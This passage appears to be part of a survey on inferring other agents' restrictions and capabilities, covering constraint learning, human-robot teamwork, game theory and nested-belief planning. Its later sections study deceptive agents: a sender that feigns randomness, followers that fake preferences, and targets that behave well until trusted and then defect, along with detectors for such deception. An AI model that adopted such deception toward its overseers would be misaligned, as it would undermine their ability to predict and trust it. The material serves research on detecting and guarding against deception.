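They tested this in a simulation of two cars driving around a circular obstacle. One car had much greater control over its speed and steering than the other. The observer used Kim's multi-task method and about 200 demonstrations. A separate program calculated each car's true tube, which was larger for the less agile car. The learned constraints roughly matched these tubes, and the errors came partly from gaps in the demonstrations. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Researchers often test ICRL on agile systems, which may explain why many have assumed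 that it recovers the failure set itself.

What this means for prediction depends on the direction of the transfer:

- **From a less agile agent to a more agile one.** An observer that learns from the car with weak brakes will expect the other to slow down 50 metres from the wall, when it can safely wait until 25. It will predict too much caution.
- **From a more agile agent to a less agile one.** An observer that uses the learned constraint as a complete list of dangerous states will think the car with weak brakes is safe at 30 metres. If it also plans with that car's own brakes, it will find the correct distance of 50.

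Qadri and colleagues expect some excess caution in the second direction too, unless the first agent is agile enough to avoid failure from anywhere outside the failure set. This seems too pessimistic when the more agile car can do everything the less agile one can. Any path that keeps the less agile car safe would then also keep the more agile one safe, so the learned constraint never rules out such a path.

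They compare the tube to a value function, which also depends on the dynamics. To get something closer to a reward function, an observer would have to separate the failures from the agent's abilities. They suggest learning a constraint from each of several agents with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. In the braking example this would give 25 metres, the same as watching the better car alone. It would help more if the agents had different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that turns well. They haven't tested the idea, and even with many agents the constraint would still include states from which none of them could have escaped failure.

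The result complicates the case for constraints, because a learned constraint may stop working when the agent changes, just as a penalty may when the rewards change. A speed limit should transfer well between vehicles, but a safe following distance learned from lorries may not apply to motorcycles.

### What an observer could watch for

For the two targets at the fork, the most informative change is a larger reward on the left. The table gives the chance of going left as somebody replaces the apple with more valuable things. It includes a third target, which dislikes going left by 30:

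| Value of what is on the left | Cannot go left | Dislikes it by 10 | Dislikes it by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.047 | almost 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.00002 |
| 40 | 0 | almost 1 | 0.9999 |

With a reward of 20 on the left, a single move to the right multiplies the odds that the agent has a restriction, rather than a dislike of 10, by about 8,100. In the original scene, one such move barely changed those odds.

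A refusal sets only a rough lower bound on the target's dislike, because a stronger dislike could also explain it. A target that disliked going left by 16 would refuse the offer of 20 less than 5% of the time, while one that disliked it by 30 would almost always refuse. If nothing worth more than 20 will be on the left, the observer doesn't need to know whether the target dislikes going left by 30 or is completely banned from it. The distinction changes the observer's prediction only when the stakes could exceed the largest penalty that still fits the target's behaviour.

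If the observer can't offer the target anything, other changes can help. If a target with a dislike of 10 becomes careless and its temperature rises to 5, it will go left 12% of the time, while a target that can't go left still won't. The observer would need independent evidence that the target had become careless.

A change in the dynamics can reveal the difference before the target reaches the fork. Suppose that a wind blows the target to the left on one in ten of its attempts to go right. A target that cannot step left by itself loses nothing, because it likes both fruits equally. If the other target dislikes being on the left, however it gets there, the wind reduces its value of going right from 1 to 0. With 1.2 available on the near side of the gate and a discount factor of 0.9, both targets passed the gate 43% of the time before the wind. The restricted target still does, but the other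 now passes only 23% of the time. If the target is the restricted one, about 30 choices at the gate would be enough, on average, to give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the restriction.

None of these tests can distinguish a target that is unable to go left from one that has promised never to go left and keeps that promise whatever the consequences. To tell them apart, the observer would have to see what the target does after someone releases it from the promise.

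## How inferred restrictions help or harm cooperation

A partner that cannot go left and one that has promised never to do so lead an observer to the same prediction, and a prediction is all the observer needs to choose its own action. Whether the prediction leaves both of them better off depends on how far their interests agree. Dafoe and colleagues, who count a physical constraint among the ways a player can commit itself to an action, describe three games in which a restriction has very different effects. In the table, cooperating means hunting stag in the Stag Hunt and swerving in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. The observer's payoff comes first:

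| Game | Both cooperate | Only the observer does | Only the partner does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the Stag Hunt, let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. The observer expects p − 1.2(1 − p) from hunting stag and 0 from hunting hare, so stag is better if p exceeds 0.545. If an unrestricted partner hunts stag 30% of the time, the observer should hunt hare. But the partner may be able to hunt only stag. Once the observer gives this restriction a probability of just over 0.35, p passes 0.545 and the observer should hunt stag too. Seeing the partner hunt stag twice in a row is enough to raise the probability of the restriction from 0.10 to 0.55. Both players get 1 if the inference is right, but the observer can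 expect to lose 0.54 if it is wrong.

The opposite restriction, where the partner can hunt only hare, can prevent cooperation. A partner that hunts stag 70% of the time when it can is worth joining, but not if the observer thinks the probability that it can hunt only hare is above 0.22.

In Chicken, a restriction helps the player who has it. Without restrictions, one equilibrium has each driver swerving half the time and expecting 0.75. If the observer knows that its partner cannot swerve, its best reply is to swerve, which gives the partner 1.5 and the observer 0.5. That is less than the observer expected without the restriction, but if it didn't know about the restriction, it would go straight half the time and expect only 0.25. The partner benefits only if the observer knows, so an unrestricted driver has a reason to pretend that it cannot swerve.

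In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish observer can exploit a partner that cannot defect, getting 1.5 by defecting and leaving the partner with −0.5. In a single round, it would defect even without knowing about the restriction, since defecting yields 0.5 more whatever the partner does. In a repeated game, knowing about the restriction changes its choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, an observer facing a tit-for-tat player gets a total of 10 from always cooperating and 1.5 from always defecting. Against a partner that cannot defect, and so cannot retaliate, it gets 10 from always cooperating and 15 from always defecting. If instead the partner can cooperate only when the observer does, the restriction favours cooperation, because the observer gets 1 per round from mutual cooperation and 0 from defecting.

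### What a partner can do around the house

In most experiments on inferred restrictions, the agents share a goal, so neither has a reason to exploit the other. The danger is that one of them makes a plan the other cannot carry out. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, where a robot does a series of tasks with an unfamiliar partner. They represent the partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether it can pick things up in the kitchen.

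The CE-CM method assumes that the robot knows the goal and the reward. After each task, the robot samples 500 possible lists of its partner's capabilities, plans the task for both agents under each list, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. It then infers that the partner has every capability that appears in more than half of the lists kept so far. These inferred capabilities still apply if the next task has a different goal.

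Tisnikar and colleagues first tried this in a simulated flat, where a robot and a simulated human tidied up and washed dishes. The robot had all 20 capabilities, and the human could overrule it when its actions conflicted with the human's plan. After five tasks, the robot's estimates were almost free of errors. The human overruled about 75% of the robot's actions at first. By the end, this had dropped below 30% for a human who could do nearly everything, and below 5% for one who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The more restricted human left the robot with fewer plans to choose from, which may explain the difference.

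The benefit was smaller in Overcooked, where two cooks can often make the same dish equally well in several ways. After five tasks, the robot was wrong about roughly two of its partner's ten capabilities. It assigned the partner far fewer impossible actions than an observer that assumed no restrictions did. However, the share of actions that the partner overruled hardly changed for two of the three partner types. The robot could rule out plans that would fail, but couldn't tell which of the remaining plans its partner had in mind. Tisnikar and colleagues conclude that an observer needs to model preferences as well. Similarly, knowing that the target can go either way at the fork doesn't tell the observer which fruit it will choose.

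People's restrictions were harder to infer. Fifteen participants each played 15 rounds of Overcooked with a simulated assistant, and the screen listed the actions they were not allowed to take. CE-CM compares what happened with a single plan for each possible list of restrictions, and people rarely followed that plan. It got 46% to 75% of the capabilities wrong, depending on the restrictions. A modified version, CE-CM-Div, uses up to 50 different plans for each list and reduced the error to between 27% and 39%.

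This is a clear improvement, but the estimates are still poor. Every participant played under three sets of restrictions in turn. One ruled out handling vegetables, and another ruled out handling plates and delivering dishes. Each of these two sets removed three of the ten capabilities, so an observer that assumed no restrictions would have been wrong about 30% of the capabilities. CE-CM-Div was wrong about 29% under the first set and 27% under the second. The test used recorded games, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would have helped anyone cook.

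### Learning a robot's limits from its helper

When two robots carry an object together, each one's movements affect what the other has to do. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, use this to infer a robot's physical limits. An observer first watches the restricted robot carry something with another robot, the demonstrator. It then takes the demonstrator's place on a new task, with obstacles in the way. There are three simulated settings:

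- **Rod.** Two agents push on opposite ends of a rod, and one of them can push only within a certain range of directions. The observer considers 2,665 possible ranges.
- **Fixed arms.** Two robot arms hold a beam. Each arm has six joints, and one or two joints of the restricted arm may turn more slowly or less far than normal. There are 172 candidates, including no restriction.
- **Mobile arms.** The arms stand on moving bases, and the restricted robot may also be unable to drive in some directions. There are 475 candidates.

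If the restricted robot never makes a certain movement, it may be unable to, or the task may not require it. The demonstrator makes the limit even harder to detect by compensating for it, so that the object still arrives, but this compensation is also evidence of the limit.

Suppose the target and a companion are carrying a basket to the left. On each step, the target either pushes or only holds on, while the companion pushes gently or hard. If the target can push left, it does so 60% of the time, and the companion pushes hard 50% of the time. If the target cannot push left, it always holds on, and the companion pushes hard 90% of the time. The observer sees the target hold on while the companion pushes hard. The target's behaviour multiplies the odds of a restriction by 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the companion's multiplies them by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Starting from even odds, two such steps raise the odds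 to about 20 to 1, whereas an observer that watched only the target would need four steps to reach that level.

Ye and colleagues calculate such probabilities by assuming that both robots are roughly Boltzmann-rational and take each other into account. For each candidate restriction c, Q(s, a, b) is the value to the team of the demonstrator's action a and the restricted robot's action b in state s. The demonstrator's policy is

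π(a|s,c) ∝ exp( E[Q(s,a,b)] / τ ),

where the expectation is over what the restricted robot is likely to do. The restricted robot's policy has the same form, but only the actions that c allows have any probability. Since each policy depends on the other, the observer updates them in turn until it has a joint prediction. Its belief in c is then

b(c) ∝ p(c) Σ p(τ) Π π(a|s,c,τ) π(b|s,c,τ),

where p(c) is the prior. The product runs over every observed step. The sum runs over possible temperatures for the two robots, because the observer doesn't know how carefully they choose. This is the same kind of Bayesian calculation as with a library of types, except that each type also predicts how somebody else will behave. An exact calculation for every state and candidate would take too long, so neural networks trained on simulated robots with known limits supply approximate values or scores.

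To test whether the demonstrator's actions help, Ye and colleagues also trained a version that sees only the restricted robot's behaviour. The table gives the share of possible limits that each method got wrong:

| Setting and number of demonstrations | CE-CM-Div | Restricted robot only | Both robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod, 1 | 0.304 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| Rod, 8 | 0.302 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Fixed arms, 1 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.031 |
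| Fixed arms, 8 | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| Mobile arms, 1 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 0.190 |
| Mobile arms, 8 | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

Watching the demonstrator roughly halves the error for the fixed arms. For the rod, it helps only when there are few demonstrations, since eight are enough to identify the limit from the restricted robot alone. For the mobile arms, it helps most with eight demonstrations, and the difference with one demonstration is well within the margin of error.

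CE-CM-Div does much worse, partly because it works from the positions the robots pass through rather than from their actions. Its error of 0.074 for the fixed arms is the same as that of an observer that always infers no restriction. The three test robots had one, one and two of the 18 possible joint restrictions, so such an observer would miss four out of 54.

The observer then used what it had inferred to plan. It simulated various sequences of its own actions, predicted how a partner with the inferred limits would respond to each, took the first action of the best sequence and planned again. The table gives success rates on the new tasks with obstacles:

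| What the observer used | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limits | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Limits inferred from both robots | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| Limits inferred by CE-CM-Div | 55.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| No information about this partner | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |
| A copy of the demonstrator's behaviour | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 27 trials, so inferring the limits instead of knowing them meant one fewer success with the rod, one fewer with the fixed arms and two fewer with the mobile arms. With the mobile arms, even an observer that knew the true limits failed eight times, so most of the remaining failures were probably due to the planning. Copying the demonstrator's behaviour succeeded in 22% to 67% of trials without obstacles but never with them, because the demonstrator's movements no longer suited the task, although the partner's limits still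 applied.

The gain over an observer with no information is easiest to interpret for the rod, where that observer assumed its partner was unrestricted. For the fixed arms, the observer with no information planned from a general prior over possible restrictions and failed even without obstacles, so its 0% doesn't show what would happen if it assumed an unrestricted partner. The 44.4% for CE-CM-Div may be a better guide, because the error of CE-CM-Div was the same as that of inferring no restriction.

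The observer also had a lot of help in these experiments. They were all simulated, and each setting tested only three restrictions. The observer knew the goals and the dynamics, saw every state and action, and had the true restriction on its list of candidates. The demonstrations came from the same model of behaviour that the observer used to interpret them. Ye and colleagues chose these assumptions to isolate the problem of inferring limits. In practice, a demonstrator may have habits that the observer's model leaves out. If the companion with the basket pushes hard 90% of the time whoever it works with, four hard pushes will wrongly multiply the odds of a restriction by about 10.

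### Hazards that only the partner knows about

A partner's restriction can also reveal something about the world. When an agent takes the longer bridge to avoid a lion, an observer that notices the detour can avoid the lion too. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of inference into an exact calculation for robots that use safety filters. A safety filter is a program that changes a robot's planned action as little as possible to keep the robot safe.

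For a round hazard with its centre at θ and radius r, the filter uses the quantity

h = (distance to θ)² − r²,

which is positive as long as the robot is outside the hazard. It requires h after the step to be at least (1 − κ) times h before it, where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot may therefore approach the hazard only gradually.

Suppose κ is 0.5 and a hazard with a radius of 1 metre is centred 5 metres ahead. Then h is 24 and must be at least 12 after the step, so the robot has to stay at least √13 ≈ 3.61 metres from the centre. If it planned to move forward 2 metres, the filter cuts this to 1.39. A partner that knows r and κ and sees both the planned and actual moves can calculate that the centre is 5 metres ahead. (The equation also has a solution at 0.58 metres, but then the hazard would be behind the robot's new position and the filter would have pushed it forwards.) In two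 dimensions, the partner can infer the hazard's direction from the direction of the correction, and its distance from the correction's size.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that one correction is enough to determine a hazard's unknown features, at least among nearby possibilities, if the filter changed the action, the robot can move in enough directions, and the correction depends on those features. For round hazards of known size, the third condition always holds and only one position fits the correction. The first condition is more restrictive. If the robot in the example had wanted to move only 1 metre, the filter would not have changed its action, and its partner could have concluded only that no such hazard is centred less than 3.73 metres ahead.

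The partner must also know what the robot wanted to do, which the method treats as observed. Robots with the same goal and planner could work this out for each other. With a human partner, an observer would have to estimate what the human wanted to do, and would face all the problems of inferring a reward.

The calculation becomes harder when the robots have to keep a set distance apart, as they do when carrying furniture. A correction may then come from the hazard, the distance rule or both, and the equations no longer have a unique solution. The method searches for a solution close to the one it would get if only the hazard caused the corrections. The paper proves that this search converges, but not that it converges to the true position. In a simulated test, it found the true position from most starting guesses.

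To stay safe, the robots take turns to be the demonstrator. The demonstrator also acts on hazards that only it knows about, while the others act only on what all the robots know. The demonstrator keeps an extra distance from each hazard, equal to the greatest distance allowed between the robots. If the hazard has a radius of 1 metre and the robots may be up to 2.2 metres apart, the demonstrator stays at least 3.2 metres from the centre, so no other robot can come closer to it than 1 metre. This protects the others even before they have inferred anything. However, the demonstrator cannot pass between two such hazards unless their centres are at least 6.4 metres apart.

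Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated runs, in which two robots had to pass two or three hazards. They compared their gradual filter with a simpler one that stops the robot only at the hazard's edge. They also compared the backwards calculation with a trial-and-error search for a hazard that would reproduce the robot's action:

| Filter and method of inference | Collisions per run | False hazards per run | Hazards found |
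|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual filter, backwards calculation | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Gradual filter, search | 0.4 | 7.4 | 80% |
| Simple filter, backwards calculation | 5.6 | 0 | 19% |
| Simple filter, search | 6.7 | 0 | 0% |

The choice of filter made the biggest difference to collisions. With the simple filter, the demonstrator often changed course only after its partner had hit the hazard. The way the demonstrator obeys a restriction therefore affects how soon its partner can learn about it. With the gradual filter, the search method found most of the hazards, but it also falsely identified more than seven per run, and a robot acting on these errors would make unnecessary detours.

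The method also worked on two four-legged robots joined by a rope. The rear robot had information about the obstacles, and the front robot inferred them from its partner's corrections. They got around a circular object and through a gap between two walls. Cameras tracked the robots' positions, and each robot had direct access to the other's filtered action, which it would not have with an unfamiliar partner.

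### Helping people with physical limits

An assistant in a home has to work out a person's limits from what it can see. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a set of simulated tasks called CHAIC. The people being helped include a child who cannot reach above 1.5 metres, a wheelchair user whose path furniture can block, and a frail person with a sixth of normal strength. The assistant sees them only through its own camera and has to infer both what they want and what they cannot do.

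An action beyond a partner's limits can still succeed, with probability exp(−δ/α)/β, where δ is how far the action exceeds the limit and α and β are constants. One success therefore doesn't show that the partner can manage without help. Similarly, an agent that breaks a soft rule once may still be subject to it.

The table gives the share of objects that the partner and helper delivered in four of the eight tasks:

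| Task | No helper | Random helper | Vision-language model | Language model with behaviour module | Helper that knows the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner without limits | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Child, high delivery point | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Wheelchair user, blocked rooms | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Frail person moving furniture | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

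The behaviour module is a separate program that recognises what the partner is doing, including failed attempts to pick things up. Helpers helped most when the partner could do least alone. Even a helper that acted at random nearly tripled the share of furniture delivered, so part of the gain came from having any helper at all.

Du and colleagues also found that helpers sometimes got in the way or gave the wrong help. The vision-language model often failed to work out which objects its partner wanted, so it followed the partner around and sometimes blocked its path. In the task with the high delivery point, the pair delivered slightly less than the child did alone. In the blocked rooms, the language models often carried objects themselves instead of first clearing the furniture so that the wheelchair user could get through.

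These results don't show how much recognising restrictions helped. The best helper knew the partner's goal, the identity of every object and the progress of the task, which alone could explain its lead. A fairer test would give two helpers the same goal and tell only one of them about the partner's limits. Du and colleagues ran the main experiments in mid-2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so newer models may do better. *Smart Help*, a related challenge from the same year, also requires a robot to infer a vulnerable user's goals and capabilities, but only indoors.

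### The cost of a wrong restriction

An observer that infers a restriction its partner doesn't have will be too cautious. In the Stag Hunt, it will turn down a partner that was willing to hunt stag. In the simulated flat, Tisnikar and colleagues tested an extreme case, a robot that assumed the human lacked every capability it had not yet seen the human use. It learned more slowly than a robot using CE-CM. A robot that assumed the human could do everything never learned and kept assigning impossible tasks.

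Inferring false restrictions also leads to needless help. A person who leaves a bulky object to the robot may be unable to lift it, or may have decided that the robot should take it. In the simulated flat, handling a plate had a cost of 1 for the human and 4 for the robot, so a robot that wrongly thought the human couldn't pick up plates would move each one itself at four times the cost. The mistake can last, because a robot that always takes over never sees whether the human could do the job.

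Talking can correct some of these mistakes. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how likely a person is to help it. After the person refused twice, the estimate fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. If the robot had treated the refusals as a fixed restriction, it would have stopped asking. An agent can also reveal its limits without words. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a robot that could not pick up small sweets hovered its arm above them to show its human partner that it needed help.

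Overestimating a partner's abilities can be dangerous. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes a person and a robot taking apart an electric car battery. If the person trusts the robot too little, they will loosen all the screws themselves. If they trust it too much, they may leave it unusual screws that it cannot handle safely. In an experiment on people's beliefs about how far a robot could reach, *Show Me What You Can Do* (2021) found that people with more accurate beliefs worked with it better. The correlation was only 0.203, so accuracy accounted for about 4% of the variation in performance. How much people said they could rely on the robot had almost no correlation (0.019) with how well they actually could rely on it.

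Relying on a restriction that the partner doesn't have can be just as unsafe. Suppose the observer wants to cross the path on the left of the fork. Compared with waiting, crossing now gains it 1 if the target goes right and loses it 100 if the target goes left and they collide. Crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of the target going left is below 1/101, or about 1%. An observer that starts with equal probabilities for the three original targets should still put that chance at 20% after one move right, 11% after three and 1.2% after ten, so it should wait until it has seen 11 moves right. An observer that treated the restriction as certain after the first move would cross straight away, with an expected loss of about 19.

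## When the other agent adapts, models back or misleads

An observer that waits for 11 moves to the right before crossing the left-hand path assumes that the target would move the same way if nobody were watching. A target that knows this rule can go right 11 times and then go left. Most of the methods so far ignore this possibility. A target that models the observer in return may act to mislead it, or to make itself easier to understand.

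### Levels of reasoning

Suppose the observer and the target stand at the fork together. Each values the apple at 1 and the berry at 2, and if both go for the same fruit, neither gets it. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 agent ignores the other agent. Every agent above level 0 assumes that the other is one level below it, as Yoshida and colleagues' hunters do.

If a level-0 agent follows the Boltzmann rule at temperature 1, it goes for the berry 73.1% of the time. A level-1 agent expects 2 × 0.269 = 0.54 from the berry and 0.73 from the apple, so it takes the apple. A level-2 agent takes the berry, a level-3 agent takes the apple, and so on. An observer that misjudges the target's level by one therefore predicts the wrong fruit. Two agents at the same level above 0 always clash by going for the same fruit, because each wrongly assumes the other is less sophisticated.

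*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) combines this kind of reasoning with planning under uncertainty. Its interactive POMDP extends the partially observable MDP (POMDP) by having the observer assign probabilities to combinations of a state and a model of the target, rather than to states alone. The model can be a simple rule, such as fixed action frequencies, or a full decision-maker with its own rewards, available actions and beliefs. These beliefs may be about the observer's beliefs, which may be about the target's, and so on. After each step, the observer works out what each model would have done, what the target would have seen, and how that would have changed the target's beliefs.

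In their example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. Listening for the tiger's growl gives its position correctly 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door. Suppose an agent with one move left has heard two growls from the left and thinks that the other agent opens a door one turn in five. If it treats the other agent as background noise, it will be 95.3% sure that the tiger is on the left. This is above the 90% it needs to open the right-hand door, so it will do so. But agents can also hear doors creak, with 90% accuracy. If a creak came with the second growl, an agent that models the other's actions will be only 89.6% sure and should listen instead.

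No program can fully compute infinitely nested beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite number of levels. A level-0 agent treats the other agent as noise, a level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 models, and so on. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) compares these levels to the hierarchical priors of Bayesian statistics.

The computation needed grows exponentially with depth. With M models at each level, planning at level l takes about as much work as solving Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is 10 POMDPs at level 1, 1,000 at level 3 and 100,000 at level 5, and even one can be extremely hard to solve. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces this work by predicting the other agent's behaviour as if that agent could see the whole state. The time these predictions take grows only linearly with depth. The approximation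 works best when the agents can sense and act precisely.

### How a deeper reasoner exploits a shallower one

Cutting off the nesting means that no agent can model anyone who reasons more deeply than it does. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) show how a deeper reasoner can exploit this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers a share to a receiver. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

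The receiver knows of three simple kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other two seek a profit, but one gains only if it keeps more than 0.1 and the other only if it keeps more than 0.5. When the receiver thinks the sender seeks a profit, it refuses low offers until the sender raises them. When it thinks the sender is random, it accepts anything, because refusing would not change later offers.

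A sender that can simulate this receiver starts with a fairly high offer. A simple profit-seeker would rarely do this, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender makes all 11 possible offers equally often, so low offers fit that conclusion and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected. This is close to feigning an inability, since the sender pretends that it can't respond to a refusal.

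Their other game is zero-sum, so whatever the row player wins, the column player loses. One of two payoff tables applies throughout. The row player knows which, but the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves, because neither sees the payoffs until the end. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
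| Second table, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. It therefore prefers the top row in the first table, where it expects 2 instead of 0.67, and the bottom row in the second. A column player that understands this can infer the table from the row and choose a column where it loses nothing. A deeper row player exploits this by playing the bottom row in the first table. The column player then infers that they are in the second table, picks the left column and loses 4. An even deeper column player recognises the deception and picks the right column, winning 2. The row player cannot model such an opponent, so it attributes its loss to random error and keeps playing the same way.

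### Noticing deception without understanding it

Alon and colleagues' remedy is to let an agent notice that it has met something outside its model. In the ultimatum game, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each kind of sender it knows. It permanently rules out a kind if the real sender fails either of two tests:

1. **Pattern.** The receiver compresses the real offers with gzip, a program for shrinking files, and compares the result with the simulated sequences. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to look random.
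2. **Reward.** The receiver checks whether its total reward so far falls within the range that the simulations produced.

When the receiver has ruled out every kind of sender it considered, it switches to an "out-of-belief" policy, which doesn't depend on its beliefs about the sender. It refuses every further offer, even though this also hurts the receiver. In the zero-sum game, the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. The deceiver can also simulate the detector, so the threat of retaliation may deter it from deceiving.

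With the detector, the sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and give away more. In the settings Alon and colleagues illustrate, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. In the zero-sum game, the row player noticed the deeper column player and returned to the safe row, and both then got 0.

A smaller gap doesn't always leave the receiver better off. Against the deceiver that needed to keep only 0.1, the best settings raised the receiver's average reward from 0.1 to about 0.2 per round, but some others more than halved it. Against the deceiver that needed to keep 0.5, the receiver earned less than 0.1 at almost every setting, because the interaction soon ended. False alarms were also common. With a sender that really was random, even the most lenient settings reduced the receiver's reward from about 0.5 to 0.4, and the strictest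 ones made a false alarm almost certain. The detector therefore lowers the receiver's reward with each honest random sender by at least as much as it raises it with each deceiver. It benefits the receiver only if deceivers are more common than honest random senders, or if it deters deceivers from playing at all.

Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a good enough imitation would escape detection. An honest mistake or an erratic agent could also set off the alarm.

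### False preferences

A target can also behave exactly as an agent with different rewards would. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds. The leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs and has to learn about them from the follower.

One of their examples amounts to a bargain over 1 unit. The leader offers the follower a share, and the follower either accepts it or takes an outside option worth α, which leaves the leader with nothing. If α is 0.2 and the leader knows it, she offers 0.2 and keeps 0.8. But if she has to infer α from the follower's choices, and the follower refuses everything below 0.99, she will conclude that α is 0.99 and offer that much.

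Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always efficiently find the best false payoffs, or ones as close to the best as it likes. The leader cannot catch the lie by looking for inconsistencies, because the follower's responses fit a possible reward function. Her only protection is that she never gets less than she could guarantee against the most hostile follower, which is 0 in this bargain. But the analysis counts only the final outcome, and the follower may lose a lot by lying while the leader is still learning. It gives up 0.3 each time it refuses an offer of 0.5.

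*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers a leader who announces in advance how she will treat each type of follower, which lets her take imitation into account. Suppose 90% of followers have an outside option of 0.2 and the rest have one of 0.99. If the leader offers each follower what it seems to require, the first group will pose as the second and she will keep 0.01. If she instead ignores what she could infer about their preferences and offers everyone 0.2, she will keep 0.72 on average.

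### Good behaviour until trusted

Suppose some targets always go right because they cannot go left, while pretenders go right until the observer crosses the left-hand path, and then go left. Before the observer crosses, both kinds go right with probability 1, so watching them doesn't change the odds between them. Since a collision loses 100 times what a safe crossing gains, the observer should cross only if it initially believed that a real restriction was more than 100 times as likely as a pretence, however many moves to the right it has seen since.

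The observer can do better if the pretender loses reward by behaving well. Suppose a pretender gives up 1 each time it goes right, gains 10 from going left once the observer trusts it, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it must go right six times first, it gives up a discounted total of 4.69 to gain 5.31. If it must go right seven times, it gives up 5.22 to gain 4.78, so it won't pretend. An observer that demands seven such moves screens out this pretender, but it would need to know roughly how much the pretender could gain.

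### Claiming to be unable to swerve

In Chicken, a driver who can swerve may gain by claiming that it can't. Suppose the observer chooses first, and a partner who can swerve is still able to do so at the last moment. If the observer swerves, the partner goes straight, and the observer gets 0.5 and the partner 1.5. If the observer goes straight, a partner who can swerve does so, which reverses those payoffs, but a partner who can't swerve crashes and both get 0. If q is the probability that the partner can't swerve, the observer expects 1.5(1 − q) from going straight, so it should swerve only if q is above 2/3.

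A successful bluff raises an able driver's payoff from 0.5 to 1.5. If bluffing carries no penalty, every able driver will claim to be unable to swerve, and the observer learns nothing from the claim. If 10% of drivers really are unable to swerve, q stays at 0.1 and the observer should go straight. To raise q to 2/3, the observer needs evidence 18 times as likely to come from an unable driver as from an able one.

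A costly signal can provide that evidence. Being believed raises an able driver's payoff by 1 and an unable driver's by 1.5, because the unable driver would otherwise crash. If sending the signal lowers either driver's payoff by between 1 and 1.5, only an unable driver gains from sending it, so the observer should believe it. If sending it lowers the payoff by only 0.4, the observer can't always believe it, because every able driver would then send it. In equilibrium, the observer then gives way to 40% of senders, and one able driver in 18 bluffs.

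An honest driver can provide some evidence more easily than a bluffer can. A driver with broken steering can let the observer inspect it. A driver that can steer could pass the inspection only by breaking its own steering, and its claim that it can't steer would then be true.

If the drivers meet repeatedly, the signal has to involve a larger loss to be convincing. With a discount factor of 0.9, being believed in every round is worth 10 to an able driver, so sending a single signal at a loss of 1.2 proves little. Past crashes are also weak evidence, because an able driver loses only 0.5 by crashing instead of swerving and may accept that loss to build a reputation.

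### Targets that want to be understood

A target may instead want the observer to model it correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes what is now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. The human therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, so neither has to be added as a separate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human who acts as if alone may do worse than one who gives up some immediate reward to inform the robot.

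The search for the best pair of strategies can be reduced to solving a POMDP. Each option in it specifies what the human would do under every possible reward function, so five moves and ten reward functions give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, options. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. The method also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the human taught, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the human got more reward.

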